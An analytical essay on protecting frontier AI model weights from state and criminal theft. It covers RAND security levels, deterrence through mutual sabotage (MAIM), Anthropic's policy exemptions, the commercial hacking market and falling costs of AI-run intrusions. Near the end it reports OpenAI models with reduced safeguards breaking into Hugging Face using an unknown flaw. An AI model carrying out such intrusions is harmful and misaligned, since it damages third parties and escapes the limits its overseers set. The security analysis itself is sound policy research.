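Aschenbrenner didn't think that the model weights of 2024 needed this protection. He wrote that stealing GPT-4 would not help China much. He worried instead about the theft of a model able to do the work of an AI researcher, just before such models began to speed up their own improvement. China could then run thousands of copies and automate its own research, even if it had been far behind until then.

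His plan for preventing this resembles a military programme. Data centres would have no connection to outside networks, and would be guarded and fortified like the most secure bases. He wanted the same protection for the machines that serve finished models, because a thief could steal the weights from those too. Researchers would work in rooms built for classified material, under constant monitoring and with less freedom to leave their jobs. Several people would have to approve any code before it ran, and the NSA or a similar agency would regularly try to break in.

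He considered protecting research secrets more urgent than protecting weights, because a new training method is useful for every later model. In 2024 he guessed that keeping such methods secret could be worth as much to the United States as ten to a hundred times more computing power. As a precedent, he cited the physicist Leo Szilard, who in 1940 persuaded Enrico Fermi not to publish measurements showing that graphite could be used in a nuclear reactor. German scientists made a faulty measurement, had nothing to check it against, and chose heavy water instead, which helped to doom their project. The example shows that withholding a single result can hold back a rival state. It is less useful as a guide to protecting weights, because Fermi withheld knowledge, and there was no finished product to steal.

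Aschenbrenner also answered the objection that security slows research. A 10% slowdown may hurt a company that accepts it alone, but he argued that the country is better off doing research at 90% speed than losing its whole lead to theft. This assumes that without his measures a rival would get everything at once. If theft is uncertain, or would give away only part of the lead, a large slowdown could lose more of the lead than the added security protects.

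In 2024 he predicted that American companies would leak key AGI breakthroughs to China within 12 to 24 months. More than two years later, Chinese models still score about six and a half months behind American ones, according to 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips*. This gap doesn't show whether he was right, because leaked research could be one reason it isn't larger.

### When to build it, and who should

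Most people who hold this view don't want SL5 for every model today. They accept tiers, but tie the highest tier to how powerful the model is and assume that the most capable thieves will try to steal it. Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues wrote their draft standard mainly for a company approaching fully automated AI research. They want developers to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029 and to switch it on within six months of deciding to.

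Some RAND researchers take a similar position in an essay for the Institute for Progress, an American think tank. They recommend developing the tools now without necessarily using all of them, which would give the country the option of SL5 without slowing AI development in the meantime. They also criticised Google for planning only SL2 protection for models that could help cause mass casualties. Google has since raised this to level 2+. *Closing the AI Security Gap* recommends a less demanding step that developers would take immediately. They would protect their riskier internal models against OC4 attackers, because a thief could use such models for cyberattacks or to cause a pandemic.

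People who hold this view disagree more sharply about the government's role. Aschenbrenner reported one security expert's estimate that even after an all-out private effort, China could probably still steal AGI weights if that were its first priority. The expert thought that getting the chance below 10% would more or less require a government project. Arnold stops short of proposing a new Manhattan Project. He would leave low-risk models unregulated, require safety evaluations for the middle tier, and require cleared staff, government-audited data centres and legal status as state secrets for high-risk models. He rejects a proposal by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to rely on mandatory disclosure, because publishing a company's safety plans does not keep spies out. The Cipher Brief article calls only for voluntary guidance, shared intelligence and a lead agency to help the industry.

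Ladish wants governments and AI companies to work together on security. He thinks commercial incentives might get companies to SL3, or in some cases SL4, but that SL5 would put any company that paid for it at a disadvantage against those that didn't. Governments also have the best attackers, who can test a defence in ways that private testers legally can't, such as by planting spies. But hackers have broken into the NSA and the FBI too, and many of the best defenders work for technology companies. Ladish is also "quite worried" about a government having sole control of such a powerful technology. Thiergart (2025), in *Security*, adds that American security clearances take too long for AI companies, which employ many foreign researchers whom they can't replace.

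Recent reports about OpenAI support Ladish's point about incentives. Former employees told reporters that staff had warned for years that foreign governments could get the company's secrets fairly easily, and some concluded that management cared more about keeping up with competitors. The Indian Express' *OpenAI employees warned about operational security lapses for years* also includes the company's reply that it invests heavily in defending against insiders, criminals and states. In August 2026, OpenAI reportedly moved a quarter of its production engineers to security work. Companies are also hiring from American intelligence agencies, according to Constantin's *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage* (2026). These hires may give them some of the expertise that Ladish thought only governments had.

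### What would weaken the argument

Most of the premises are factual, so evidence could change how much weight each one deserves.

| Premise | Evidence that would weaken it |
|---|---|
| Leading states will rank weight theft among their top few operations | Signs that they prefer to buy chips, recruit researchers or distil models, and pursue weights only through ordinary operations |
| The developer may not notice a theft | Realistic tests in which state-grade attackers try to move weights out and the developer reliably catches them |
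| A state thief may pass on or lose its copy | A record of states keeping comparable stolen tools to themselves |
| Security takes longer to build than dangerous capabilities | A developer that reaches SL4 or SL5 within months, or a marked slowdown in AI progress |
| Companies cannot or will not do it alone | A company that withstands government attackers using only its own staff and money |

Some evidence already weighs against the premise about onward transfer. China's Ministry of Commerce has proposed an export ban on AI tools capable of attacking critical infrastructure, as Ding and Anderson report in *Chinese AI firms scale back cyber capabilities amid proposed export ban*, and Alibaba has withheld the weights of its newest flagship model. A government that restricts its own companies' models would probably not give a stolen one to outsiders. The proposal is weaker evidence about whether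 China could stop others from stealing its copy.

Even someone who accepts every premise in the table has to decide how much to spend on reducing the remaining risk. Ladish guessed that SL5 would take about a third of an AI company's budget. A defender who cares only about the misuse goal might spend that much to stop criminals and terrorists from getting the weights through a state if a stolen model could be used to kill millions, but not if it would only make known attacks somewhat easier.

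## The case against making secrecy from great powers the goal

Ladish and Aschenbrenner treat a great power's theft of a frontier model as a disaster worth spending heavily to prevent. Other writers are just as keen to keep such models from terrorists, but they question whether anyone should try to hide them from another great power. Some think peace depends on each side being able to see and disrupt the other's AI projects. Anthropic's policy suggests that developers who follow the same safety rules need not fear theft by each other. Others worry about what a country or company would do with a lead that nobody else could match. Few of these writers discuss RAND's security levels, so readers have to infer some of what their views imply about how much protection is needed.

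### Deterrence between great powers

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) presents the best-known version of the argument from deterrence. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, a research nonprofit; Eric Schmidt used to run Google; and Alexandr Wang was then head of the data company Scale AI. They divide a government's work on superintelligence, AI that surpasses people in nearly every field, into three parts: deterrence, which means discouraging rival powers from racing to superintelligence; nonproliferation, which means keeping AI that could serve as a weapon away from terrorists and other rogue actors; and competitiveness, which means strengthening the country's own economy and armed forces. The misuse goal belongs to nonproliferation, and the danger from rival states falls mainly under deterrence.

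*AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025) restates, in reply to critics, the reasoning behind a stand-off called mutual assured AI malfunction, or MAIM. A state with sole access to superhuman AI scientists could invent new weapons much faster than anyone else, and might find a defence against its rivals' nuclear missiles. Its rivals could not trust a promise to use this power peacefully, so they would want to stop the project before it succeeded.

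Hendrycks and Khoja think that states could sabotage a rival's AI project. Frontier data centres are too large and give off too much heat to put underground easily, security at most AI companies is lax, and a powerful state could delay supplies of the best chips for months or years. A worried government would begin by spying on the project. It could then secretly degrade training runs, and later launch open cyberattacks or strike the data centres. If every government expects this response, none has much reason to race to build superintelligence. Under this arrangement, called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), states threaten to attack a project before it is finished, rather than to retaliate after an attack as in nuclear deterrence.

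*Superintelligence Strategy* seeks information security against terrorists and insiders but does not ask companies to keep out the most capable states. It lists stolen weights on its ladder of escalation between rivals. Since RAND places well-resourced terrorist organisations and disgruntled employees in OC3, the strategy seems to need something like SL3. Hendrycks and Khoja go further and advise against hardening AI projects so heavily that a rival would see it as a drastic escalation.

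Protecting weights may not be hardening of this kind. To deter a project, a rival has to know roughly what the project is doing and be able to disrupt it, but doesn't need a copy of the model. The table gives a rough estimate of how some security measures would affect each of these abilities.

| Measure | Copying the weights | Learning what the project is doing | Disrupting the project |
|---|---|---|---|
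| Hardware limits on how fast data leaves storage | Much harder | Little change, since a useful report is tiny beside terabytes of weights | Little change |
| Cutting weight storage off from outside networks | Much harder | Somewhat harder | Remote tampering harder, physical attack unaffected |
| Vetting and monitoring staff | Harder | Harder | Harder if the saboteur needs an insider |
| Burying or dispersing data centres | Little change | Harder | Physical attack much harder |

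A developer could therefore make its weights very hard to copy while leaving its data centres visible and vulnerable. This would serve the denial goal without weakening MAIM much.

Some supporters of MAIM think that theft helps keep the peace. Someone who appears to have worked on the original MAIM paper commented under Wildeford and Delaney's critical essay, *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, that stealing weights is arguably a way of maiming a rival, because it narrows the gap between the two countries. Hendrycks and Khoja suggest that a country with a weak AI industry, such as Russia, might prefer a preventive war if it lost hope of disrupting its rivals' projects or stealing their best models. If so, a perfect defence against foreign intelligence services could make war more likely. But this is a guess about how a government would behave under extreme fear, and a country without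 many chips would not catch up just by obtaining a model.

More generally, *Against racing to AGI* (2025) points out that if AI projects became very resistant to cyberattack and other sabotage, MAIM would depend entirely on threats of missile attack, which would make it dangerously unstable. Even someone who doesn't want rivals to have the weights therefore has reason to worry about SL5. Cutting systems off from outside networks and screening out foreign agents would take away a rival's milder options, leaving it to choose between accepting the project and bombing it.

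### Whether the stand-off would hold

MAIM works only if each side can tell when the other is close to developing dangerous AI. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) says the stability of such a regime depends on whether each side can monitor and sabotage the other's AI projects well enough, though it adds that governments could deliberately increase both abilities. In the AI Frontiers essay *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025), Jason Ross Arnold doubts that they can monitor each other well enough. Spies can count chips and data centres, but they are more likely to miss better algorithms. The Chinese company DeepSeek surprised many American officials and developers in January 2025 with a model that had cost much less than its American counterparts. Progress might also come too fast for a foreign government to respond, and in the United States it is spread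 over at least a dozen companies.

Arnold worries that American officials who saw China stockpiling advanced chips might order sabotage when China was only preparing a national cloud computing service, or that they might miss a new kind of model until it was too late to stop it. He also points out that spying to monitor a rival's progress is hard to distinguish from stealing its secrets to get ahead. A developer that finds an intruder therefore can't know whether the intruder wants to reassure a nervous government or to copy the model. The safest response is to keep the intruder out, but that also reduces the visibility into rivals' progress that MAIM needs.

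Hendrycks and Khoja reply that poor visibility would make any race to superintelligence dangerous, with or without MAIM. They want governments to improve visibility through inspections, verification of chip locations, and continuing talks. They also want governments to watch for an "intelligence recursion," in which AI systems do AI research entirely by themselves rather than assisting humans as they do today. By most projections, they say, a recursion would take months or years to produce superintelligence, so rivals would have time to act. If it took only days or weeks, they would set the threshold for action at an earlier stage of development. The reply is reasonable, but inspections and earlier thresholds would need the cooperation that MAIM is supposed to bring about.

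Another dispute is over whether anyone would believe a threat to attack data centres. Wildeford and Delaney cite the American nuclear posture review of 2018, which said that the United States might answer a sufficiently damaging cyberattack with nuclear weapons. China might therefore risk American domination rather than attack American data centres. Hendrycks and Khoja cite similar statements by American generals to argue that a threat can deter even when its exact trigger is undefined. They note that no rival has taken down the American power grid, although the United States has never defined precisely what would provoke a response. But if vague nuclear threats work this well, they should also deter the attacks on data centres that MAIM relies on.

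Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025), in *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, a RAND commentary, argue that a state threatened with sabotage loses its project whether it gives the project up or has it sabotaged, so it may as well carry on and hope to finish first. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that threats can still do some good when they don't stop a project. They may push the state towards less risky methods, or make it divert money from research to protection. A state that puts up with all of this and refuses to talk has also shown the others what it intends. Hendrycks and Khoja thereby concede that a determined state could keep going, so the threats might only slow it down.

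Not all the critics want stronger protection for weights. Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, argues that neither the United States nor China could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without nuclear weapons. He expects superintelligence to arrive in many small steps, at different speeds in different fields. If he is right, no single model would give its owner lasting control over everyone else, and keeping one from a rival would matter less than Aschenbrenner thought.

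Mazarr still wants the United States to avoid falling decisively behind and to make its AI industry harder to attack. But he also wants each country to promise not to attack the other's AI projects, and his main priority is making society resilient to misuse and accidents. He expects few of the deliberate misuses to come from great powers, and gives the example of an individual or group that invents a lethal pathogen and tries to manufacture it. His view gives a defender a strong reason to pursue the misuse goal and a weaker one to pursue the denial goal, but it doesn't justify leaving anything open to sabotage. In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, written for RAND, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) propose a similar approach. They would neither race to AGI nor restrict progress towards it, and would concentrate on making the AI industry resilient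 and countering adversaries' AI-enabled forces.

Even if deterrence through MAIM worked, it would do little to stop a state from using a finished model as a weapon. MAIM is meant to stop a project that needs huge data centres and many months of work. A government that has stolen a model good at finding software flaws can start using it in ordinary data centres, and the victims may first learn of the theft when their systems fail. A developer with such a model therefore has reason to guard the weights against foreign intelligence services for as long as that danger lasts, even if it does not want to preserve a national lead.

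### Rivals under the same rules

Anthropic gives a different reason why developers might not need to secure their weights against a great power. Its recommendation of roughly SL4 for models that automate AI research covers only attackers outside a credible industry-wide safety regime, so developers inside the regime would not have to protect their weights from each other. Its recommendation for novel chemical and biological weapons has a similar exemption, but its recommendation for known ones does not.

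The exemption makes sense if the aim is to prevent catastrophe. Ladish feared that a thief would be less careful with a model than its developer. A stolen copy adds much less danger if outsiders can make the foreign developer holding it follow the same rules as everyone else. The original developer would still lose its commercial advantage, and its country might lose a technological lead, so the exemption wouldn't satisfy someone who wants that lead for its own sake.

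Anthropic doesn't spell out what would make a regime credible. It suggests that independent third parties should decide which developers have to argue that their systems are safe, and whether those arguments are good enough. If this is done through national laws, it wants governments to harmonise them. A regime that covered both American and Chinese developers would need each side to believe that the other was complying, which would take much more than a shared set of documents.

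Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, describes some of the rules and institutions that could govern AI. Companies would tell their government before starting a large training run, and regulators might eventually have to approve it. Auditors would check how data centres used their chips. An international agency, modelled on the one that inspects nuclear facilities, would check whether each country enforced its rules, and only countries that passed could import the most advanced chips. A registry would record where each chip went. Belfield thinks this is practical because the industry is so concentrated. Many steps in the AI supply chain involve only one to three companies, whereas the nuclear goods that governments control have between 6 and 59 manufacturers each.

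Most of these checks are designed to catch secret training, which seriously limits their use here because a stolen model has already been trained. The thief only has to run it, which takes far fewer chips and can look like ordinary commercial work. One method Belfield describes sends cryptographic challenges to randomly chosen chips. A chip that doesn't respond in time may be busy with an unreported training run. The auditor learns whether the chip is in use, but not what it is computing. This protects the privacy of honest companies, but it also means the auditor couldn't tell whether a data centre was running its owner's model or a stolen one.

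To justify Anthropic's exemption, a regime would therefore have to verify at least four things:

- Members report their large training runs and don't hide any.
- They apply the agreed safeguards to every powerful model they run, including any copy they took from someone else.
- They protect those models from thieves outside the regime. Otherwise, a terrorist group could go to whichever member had the weakest security.
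- Their governments follow the rules too. A promise by a Chinese company would mean little if a Chinese intelligence service could use the same weights in secret, and the same is true of American companies and agencies.

The last condition is probably the hardest to check, since intelligence services don't normally let foreign inspectors see their computers. The regime would also need a way to respond to cheating. Belfield suggests cutting off the supply of chips, though that would do little to stop someone from running a stolen model on chips they already had. *Refining MAIM* (2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, recalls Eliezer Yudkowsky's harsher 2023 proposal for an international moratorium on frontier AI, with members willing to destroy a rogue data centre from the air. Members would first have to find the data centre, and a stolen model could run in one that looked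 like any other.

An agreement of this kind would leave the misuse goal almost unchanged. Terrorists and criminals would not join, and North Korea might not either. If every great power joined, these outsiders would be the strongest attackers developers had to plan for. Anthropic's approach might then allow protection below SL4 for models that automate research, depending on how capable the outsiders were. Developers would still need the precautions against opportunistic theft that Anthropic recommends for models that help with known weapons.

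There is good reason to be cautious about using the exemption, because governments can leave an agreement much faster than developers can build SL4 or SL5 security, and they would keep any weights they had already copied. A developer that relaxed its defences during ten years of cooperation might have to rebuild them just when relations broke down. Belfield expects the institutions he proposes to take years or decades to build. In the meantime, he wants companies to seek help from their governments' intelligence and security agencies, especially with SL4 and SL5. An agreement could eventually make defence against great powers less urgent, but developers should not rely on one before it exists.

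Hendrycks and Khoja think that wary governments won't accept a voluntary halt without a reliable way to detect and stop violations. They think the threat of sabotage could provide the enforcement and push states towards proper inspections. Mazarr also doubts that promises between the United States and China would be enough on their own, but he would start with formal assurances and build on those. He disagrees with Hendrycks and Khoja about whether threats would make an agreement easier to reach. Neither approach gives a developer much reason to assume today that a foreign government will leave its weights alone.

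### The danger of a lead nobody can challenge

A third group of objections concerns the lead that secrecy is meant to protect. Aschenbrenner hoped that American developers would use a long lead to make their systems safe. Foreign governments have no particular reason to believe that they would, and greater secrecy makes it harder for those governments to check. Hendrycks and Khoja write that Russia would not be reassured by an American promise to use superintelligence only for peaceful purposes. Even American allies might worry, because they would suffer too if the developers lost control of their system.

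People in the leading country have reason to worry about who controls a secret model at home, as well as about foreign spies. Someone who wants to seize power normally needs the cooperation of soldiers, officials and analysts, some of whom may refuse. If AI systems could do much of their work, those refusals would matter less. If such a model existed in secret, the few people with access to it might gain a great deal of power before courts, legislators or voters knew what it could do.

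Anthropic recognises part of this danger, since the controls it recommends for models that automate research apply even to a company's chief executive. Physical barriers around a data centre do not protect against insiders. Restricting access to a handful of people could even make the problem worse, unless someone outside that group can see what they are doing.

Belfield proposes spreading control more widely through a joint project in which the United States, its allies and private companies would carry out the largest training runs at heavily secured sites. He expects it to be more legitimate and less prone to misuse than a project run by one technology company or one country. Allies would have some say over how the project's models were used. But a government outside the alliance could still see the project as an attempt at domination, and Belfield leaves agreements with adversaries until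 the last stage of his plan.

Some people who worry about concentrated power would still keep a national lead, depending partly on who would otherwise have it. Arnold warns in AI Frontiers that if China reached superintelligence first, the result could be a totalitarian government that nobody could remove. Wildeford and Delaney note that by accepting MAIM, the United States would help lock in the present balance of power and give up the chance to use AI to make the world more liberal and democratic. Someone who trusts American institutions to limit their own power may consider this a serious loss, while someone who doesn't will see danger in the United States having that chance.

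Leaving the weights open to theft would be a poor way to deal with any of this. If a foreign intelligence service stole them, the model would have a second powerful holder, perhaps one with fewer limits on what it could do, which could use the model before anyone knew it had a copy. The model still would not belong to the public, smaller countries or the courts.

It makes more sense to keep the weights secret without keeping the project secret. A developer can refuse to let anyone copy a model while telling outsiders what it can do, who uses it and how well the safeguards work. Anthropic, for example, plans to publish risk reports, with some redactions and at least one external reviewer for its most capable models. Such reports don't remove the danger of a powerful lead, and a government project might refuse to publish them. But they would give outsiders some way to check the people who control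 a model, without leaving its weights within reach of a foreign intelligence service.

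## Whether criminals and terrorists can hire state-grade hackers

Tiered security serves the misuse goal only if criminals and terrorists cannot attack at the level RAND calls OC4, which is the level of leading state hackers' ordinary operations. Few of them could build that ability themselves. British counter-terrorism police say on their website ProtectUK that most terrorist groups almost certainly lack the skill to significantly disrupt the country's businesses and infrastructure with cyberattacks. They cite the defacement of health service websites in 2017 as an example of what such groups can do.

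A group with money may not need its own skilled hackers, though, if it can hire them. A gang that paid for an OC4 operation would be an OC4 attacker for as long as it could keep paying. It would have to buy the work of about 100 people for a year, along with a state's infrastructure and legal cover.

### What is for sale

In April 2023 Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), part of the signals intelligence agency GCHQ, published an assessment of the commercial hacking market. Computer Weekly's *CyberUK 23* (2023) reports that the NCSC found an organised industry selling ready-made tools, bespoke services and working zero-days. The NCSC judged that the industry was becoming sophisticated enough to rival hacking groups that work for hostile intelligence agencies. More than 80 countries had bought commercial spyware over the previous decade, according to The Record's *More than 80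 countries have purchased spyware, British cyber agency warns*. The NCSC expected any oversight of the trade to be hard to enforce.

The NCSC was using a broad idea of capability, so its comparison with state hackers does not by itself refute the premise behind tiered security. Annabel W, an NCSC assessment team leader, explains in *From the cyber proliferation threat all the way to Pall Mall* that the analysts could judge how sophisticated a product was, how well it did what the buyer needed, or how many people could get hold of it, and they decided to consider all three. A buyer may have spyware as good as any state's and still be unable to run a year-long campaign against a well-guarded company.

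A speaker at a Chatham House event described the hacking market as a spectrum, with companies that sell to governments at one end, criminal marketplaces for software flaws at the other, and hackers for hire somewhere between. For a group that wants model weights, the important difference is what it would still have to do after paying.

| Product | What the buyer gets | What the buyer still needs |
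|---|---|---|
| Contracted intrusion | Hackers who carry out the break-in | A firm that will accept the target and hand over what it takes |
| Commercial spyware | Control of chosen people's phones | A way from those phones to the weights |
| Zero-day | A means of exploiting one unknown flaw | A target that runs the flawed software, and a team to do the rest of the work |
| Access to a compromised network | A foothold that somebody else gained | A seller who has the right network, and a team to do the rest of the work |

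### Paying for the whole job

Paying hackers to carry out an intrusion comes closest to hiring a state-grade team, because the client needs no technical skill. Legal Futures' *GCHQ* quotes the NCSC's warning to law firms that hackers for hire give their clients "technical capabilities and deniability". The known victims are mostly much easier targets than a frontier AI company. Chatham House's *Selling digital insecurity* (2023) describes an Israeli group, Team Jorge, that boasted of manipulating more than 30 elections with disinformation and leaks of hacked material. It also describes commercial hackers who planted false evidence on the devices of Indian human rights defenders before the police arrested them.

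These cases show that hackers for hire will do serious harm for money, but not that any such firm could steal terabytes of data from a company that was watching for it. A successful theft might also never appear in the public record, because clients pay for deniability.

Hourly rates give a rough idea of what a larger job would cost. *AI “Watershed Moment” or expensive pen tester?*, Bowley's blog post about AI hacking tests, uses British rates of $125 to $190 an hour for an experienced security tester. At those rates, 100 people working 1,800 hours each would cost about $23 million to $34 million. This is well above the $10 million that RAND allows for an OC4 operation, perhaps because a state pays its hackers less and already owns much of what they use. Firms in poorer countries would also charge less than British ones.

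A rich criminal organisation might be able to raise that much money, but few terrorist groups could. A client could also hire a smaller team. At the same rates, thirty people for a year would cost roughly $7 million to $10 million, which puts the operation between OC3 and OC4. SL3 is meant to stop ten people working for several months, so a developer with SL3 protection can't assume that it would stop thirty people working for a year. Anthropic gives the example of a team that has millions of dollars and is capable of building a novel biological weapon. Such a team might barely be able to afford this contract, and it would also need money for a laboratory.

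### Spyware and the second-hand trade

Oliver Dowden, then a senior British minister, said in 2023 that only a handful of powerful states used to have tools like the Pegasus spyware (Insurance Journal, 2023). Most publicly known targets of such spyware are individuals such as journalists, dissidents and officials, but technology companies' staff can be targets too. Chatham House mentions reports that the Greek intelligence services used spyware on the device of a manager at Meta, which develops AI models.

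Spyware would mainly help a thief prepare another attack on an AI developer. By reading an engineer's messages, the thief might learn who has access to the weights, how the approval process works, or which employee has debts. But the weights are not stored on anyone's phone. If staff can work with them only through software that hinders copying, as RAND recommends at SL3, a thief who has compromised a phone would still have to do most of the work of stealing the weights.

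The best evidence that state-grade tools reach criminals is a set of iPhone exploits (code that takes advantage of software flaws) called Coruna. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Coruna* (2026) traces it through three groups of users in a single year. In February 2025, Google found a customer of a surveillance company using parts of it. That summer, a suspected Russian espionage group used it against visitors to Ukrainian websites. By the end of the year, a profit-seeking group operating from China had put the whole kit of 23 exploits on fake financial websites and used it to steal cryptocurrency from visitors with vulnerable phones.

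Nobody has publicly established how the kit changed hands, though Google suspects an active market in "second hand" zero-days. The Hacker News' *Coruna iOS Exploit Kit Uses 23 Exploits* (2026) reports that the security company iVerify found similarities between the kit and earlier tools from groups affiliated with the US government. iVerify also called the criminal campaign the first observed mass exploitation of iPhones.

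By the time the criminals used Coruna, however, the newest iPhone software it could attack was two years old. Apple had fixed the flaws, so up-to-date phones were safe from it. This may be typical of second-hand tools, since a state has little reason to give up one that still works on its best targets. A security team that installs updates promptly can therefore keep out many of the state-grade tools that criminals get second-hand. Updates would not protect it from a criminal who bought a flaw while it was still secret.

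### An executive who sold to a Russian broker

Peter Williams, who sold newer material, was general manager of Trenchant, a division of the American defence contractor L3Harris that develops hacking tools for governments. The Department of Justice's *Former General Manager for U.S. Defense Contractor Sentenced to 87 Months* reports that he stole eight exploit components over three years and sold them to a Russian broker. His employer had meant to sell them only to the US government and selected allies. Williams pleaded guilty in October 2025 and received his sentence in February 2026.

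Williams signed several written contracts with the broker, each providing for an initial payment and further periodic payments for follow-on support. This support partly answers the objection that a purchased exploit soon stops working, because the seller can help the buyer keep it useful.

The US Treasury identified the broker as Operation Zero and imposed sanctions on it. MeriTalk's *Treasury Sanctions Russian Exploit Broker Operation Zero* quotes the department as saying the broker resold the stolen tools to "at least one unauthorized user". That user could have been a state, a company or a gang. The sanctions also covered two members of the Trickbot cybercrime group, according to Cybersecurity Help's *US sanctions Russian cyber broker Operation Zero*. This suggests the broker may have had contacts in organised crime, but it isn't evidence that Trickbot received the tools.

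A well-funded criminal group could have afforded the prices the broker paid. Prosecutors said that Williams sold the components for up to $4 million, or at most $500,000 each. Lawfare reports that he made $1.3 million, or about $160,000 each. RAND gives an OC3 operation up to $1 million, so such a group could have bought a few components at those prices, though the broker presumably charged more when it resold them. The best phone exploits are far more expensive. SecurityWeek reports that Operation Zero offers tens of millions of dollars for them, more than RAND's budget for an entire OC4 operation.

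Buying one zero-day would probably not raise a criminal group above OC3. RAND's experts thought it quite feasible for such a group to find one itself, but did not think it would have a ready supply. To attack a well-defended network, a group will need several flaws in the software the company uses, and will have to replace any that the defenders discover. A long contract with a broker might provide these to a client with enough money and patience.

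### Buying a way in

Some criminals break into networks and sell the access. A buyer skips the first stage of an attack, which would be an advantage over the OC3 outsider in RAND's scheme, who starts with no access. But the seller can only offer networks that somebody has already broken into. If an AI developer detects intruders quickly, access to its systems will rarely be for sale, and will not last long when it is.

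A supplier is more likely to be the weak point, as one reportedly was when unauthorised users gained access to Anthropic's Mythos. But a developer can stop purchased access from leading directly to a copy of the weights by keeping them out of its vendors' systems. The buyer would then still need a skilled team to move from an ordinary account to the storage system and get terabytes of data out past the company's monitoring.

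### What money does not buy easily

Several routes that separate OC4 from OC3, such as planting a spy among job candidates, depend little on hacking tools. A state can intercept communications on its own territory, tamper with equipment before a company buys it, or wait years for an agent to get the right job. Its employees can do this without fear of arrest at home. A hired team charges for its time, and its client may lose interest or run out of money before a slow operation succeeds.

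The important exception is an insider already in place. RAND's experts thought bribery quite feasible even for OC3 attackers, and the Williams case shows why. Lawfare notes that Williams had worked for Australia's signals intelligence agency before he joined the contractor. SecurityWeek reports that he fired an employee he blamed for a leak, while his own thefts went undetected. In 2023 the NCSC warned that money might tempt state employees and contractors into this kind of work.

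A criminal group that wanted weights might therefore do better to pay someone inside the AI company than to hire a hundred hackers. RAND puts insiders in OC3, so this is consistent with the premise that non-state attackers stay below OC4. But a developer relying on that premise has to provide the full protection against insiders that SL3 requires. Anthropic's ASL-3 and Google's level 2+ both fall short of SL3.

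A thief also has to find a seller willing to take the job. A hacking firm can target dissidents or law firms for years with little trouble, especially if its own government tolerates it. If it stole a frontier model for terrorists, it could expect every major intelligence service to pursue it, including the one that used to protect it. It might refuse the job or inform on the client, perhaps to improve its relationship with its government. Operation Zero claims to sell only to buyers outside NATO, so at least some sellers choose their customers, though this restriction would not exclude most terrorists or criminals.

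Clients also have reason to distrust hired hackers, who would handle the weights first and could easily keep a copy. A frontier model might be worth more to a rival state than any criminal could pay, so the hackers would be tempted to sell it again or cheat the client. Clients can hide their purpose by ordering only part of the operation, such as access to a supplier, but then they need enough skill to finish the rest themselves.

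A deal is still possible. A ransomware gang that wanted a model for its own use would frighten sellers less than a terrorist group would, and might already know the right people. The groups most likely to want mass deaths face the greatest obstacles. They have less money and fewer criminal contacts than a gang does, and the people they approach have more reason to turn them in.

### The ten groups that Anthropic left out

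In its 2025 policy, Anthropic excluded roughly ten non-state groups from the attackers covered by its ASL-3 standard. These groups had state-level resources or backing and could develop new kinds of attack that use zero-days. Elsewhere in the policy, Anthropic summarised the standard as protection against theft by non-state adversaries, without mentioning this exception.

With this exclusion, Anthropic concedes that some non-state groups can attack at roughly the level of a state, so "non-state" can't be shorthand for OC3. Anthropic expected these groups to gain little from the weights, but it did not argue that they would fail to steal them. If it underestimated what even one of them could gain, a developer could meet ASL-3 and still lose the weights to a group the misuse goal is supposed to stop.

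How much the concession matters depends on who the groups are, and Anthropic did not name them in its description of the standard. Some may be private in name only, such as contractors for an intelligence service. A theft by such a group would in practice be a theft by a state, which might control what happened to the copy. Others may be rich criminal organisations acting for themselves, which would be a more serious problem for tiered security.

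It is also unclear whether Anthropic would have excluded a group that bought its zero-days. The exclusion covers groups able to develop such attacks, so Anthropic would apparently still have had to defend against an ordinary cybercrime gang with a purchased exploit under ASL-3. On that reading, a growing exploit market makes ASL-3 harder to meet. If Anthropic instead meant to exclude anyone who could use a zero-day, the market could raise the number of excluded groups well above ten.

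For now, nearly all terrorist groups and most criminals probably stay below OC4. A few groups with state backing do not, and any criminal organisation willing to spend tens of millions of dollars on one theft may not either. A developer could still reasonably assume that all non-state attackers stay below OC4 when protecting a model that helps beginners with known weapons, since groups with that much money can hire chemists instead. The assumption is much less safe for a model that could help a well-funded team create new weapons.

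### How far AI lowers the price

Skilled labour accounts for most of the cost of a contracted intrusion, so cheap AI hackers could change these conclusions quickly. According to *Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026), the NCSC reported in March 2026 that, over eighteen months, the best public models had gone from almost no progress on a simulated attack on a company network to completing more than half of it. A full attempt cost about £65.

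At £65 per attempt, a gang with RAND's OC3 budget of $1 million could pay for more than ten thousand attempts, but no public model had completed the attack at that time. The models did badly at reverse engineering (working out how a program functions without its source code) and at managing several processes at once. Their activity was also fairly easy to detect. The first few attempts against a company would probably alert its defenders, so later attempts would be less likely to succeed.

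Within months, the strongest models could finish a test of this kind. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) describes The Last Ones, a simulated corporate network used by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), in which a model must complete 32 steps to take sensitive data from a protected internal database. Anthropic's Mythos Preview completed all 32 in three of ten attempts. Bowley estimated the cost at $2,900 to $3,500 per success, compared with $1,750 to $2,625 for a human expert who needed 14 hours. AISI puts the human time at roughly 20 hours, which would raise the expert's fee to between $2,500 and $3,800 at Bowley's rates. On these figures, by the spring of 2026 using AI for an intrusion cost roughly as much as hiring a skilled person, and was not almost free.

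Woodward and Rogoyski report that by July the strongest closed models were succeeding six or seven times in ten. If a run still cost what Bowley estimated, each success would cost about half as much as before. A gang can also run many copies of an AI at once, whereas it would have to find and pay each of a hundred human experts.

The test network, with about 20 machines, is a much easier target than a frontier developer. AISI notes that such simulations lack active defenders and defensive tools, and that models face no penalty for setting off alerts. A model that completes the course might therefore be caught early in a real company. There is some evidence from outside the laboratory, though. The OpenAI models that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 were running with reduced safeguards and used a previously unknown flaw. Expert Insights' *Frontier AI Models Are An Opportunity For Security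 Teams* reports that Google has disrupted the first campaign to use a zero-day exploit developed by AI.

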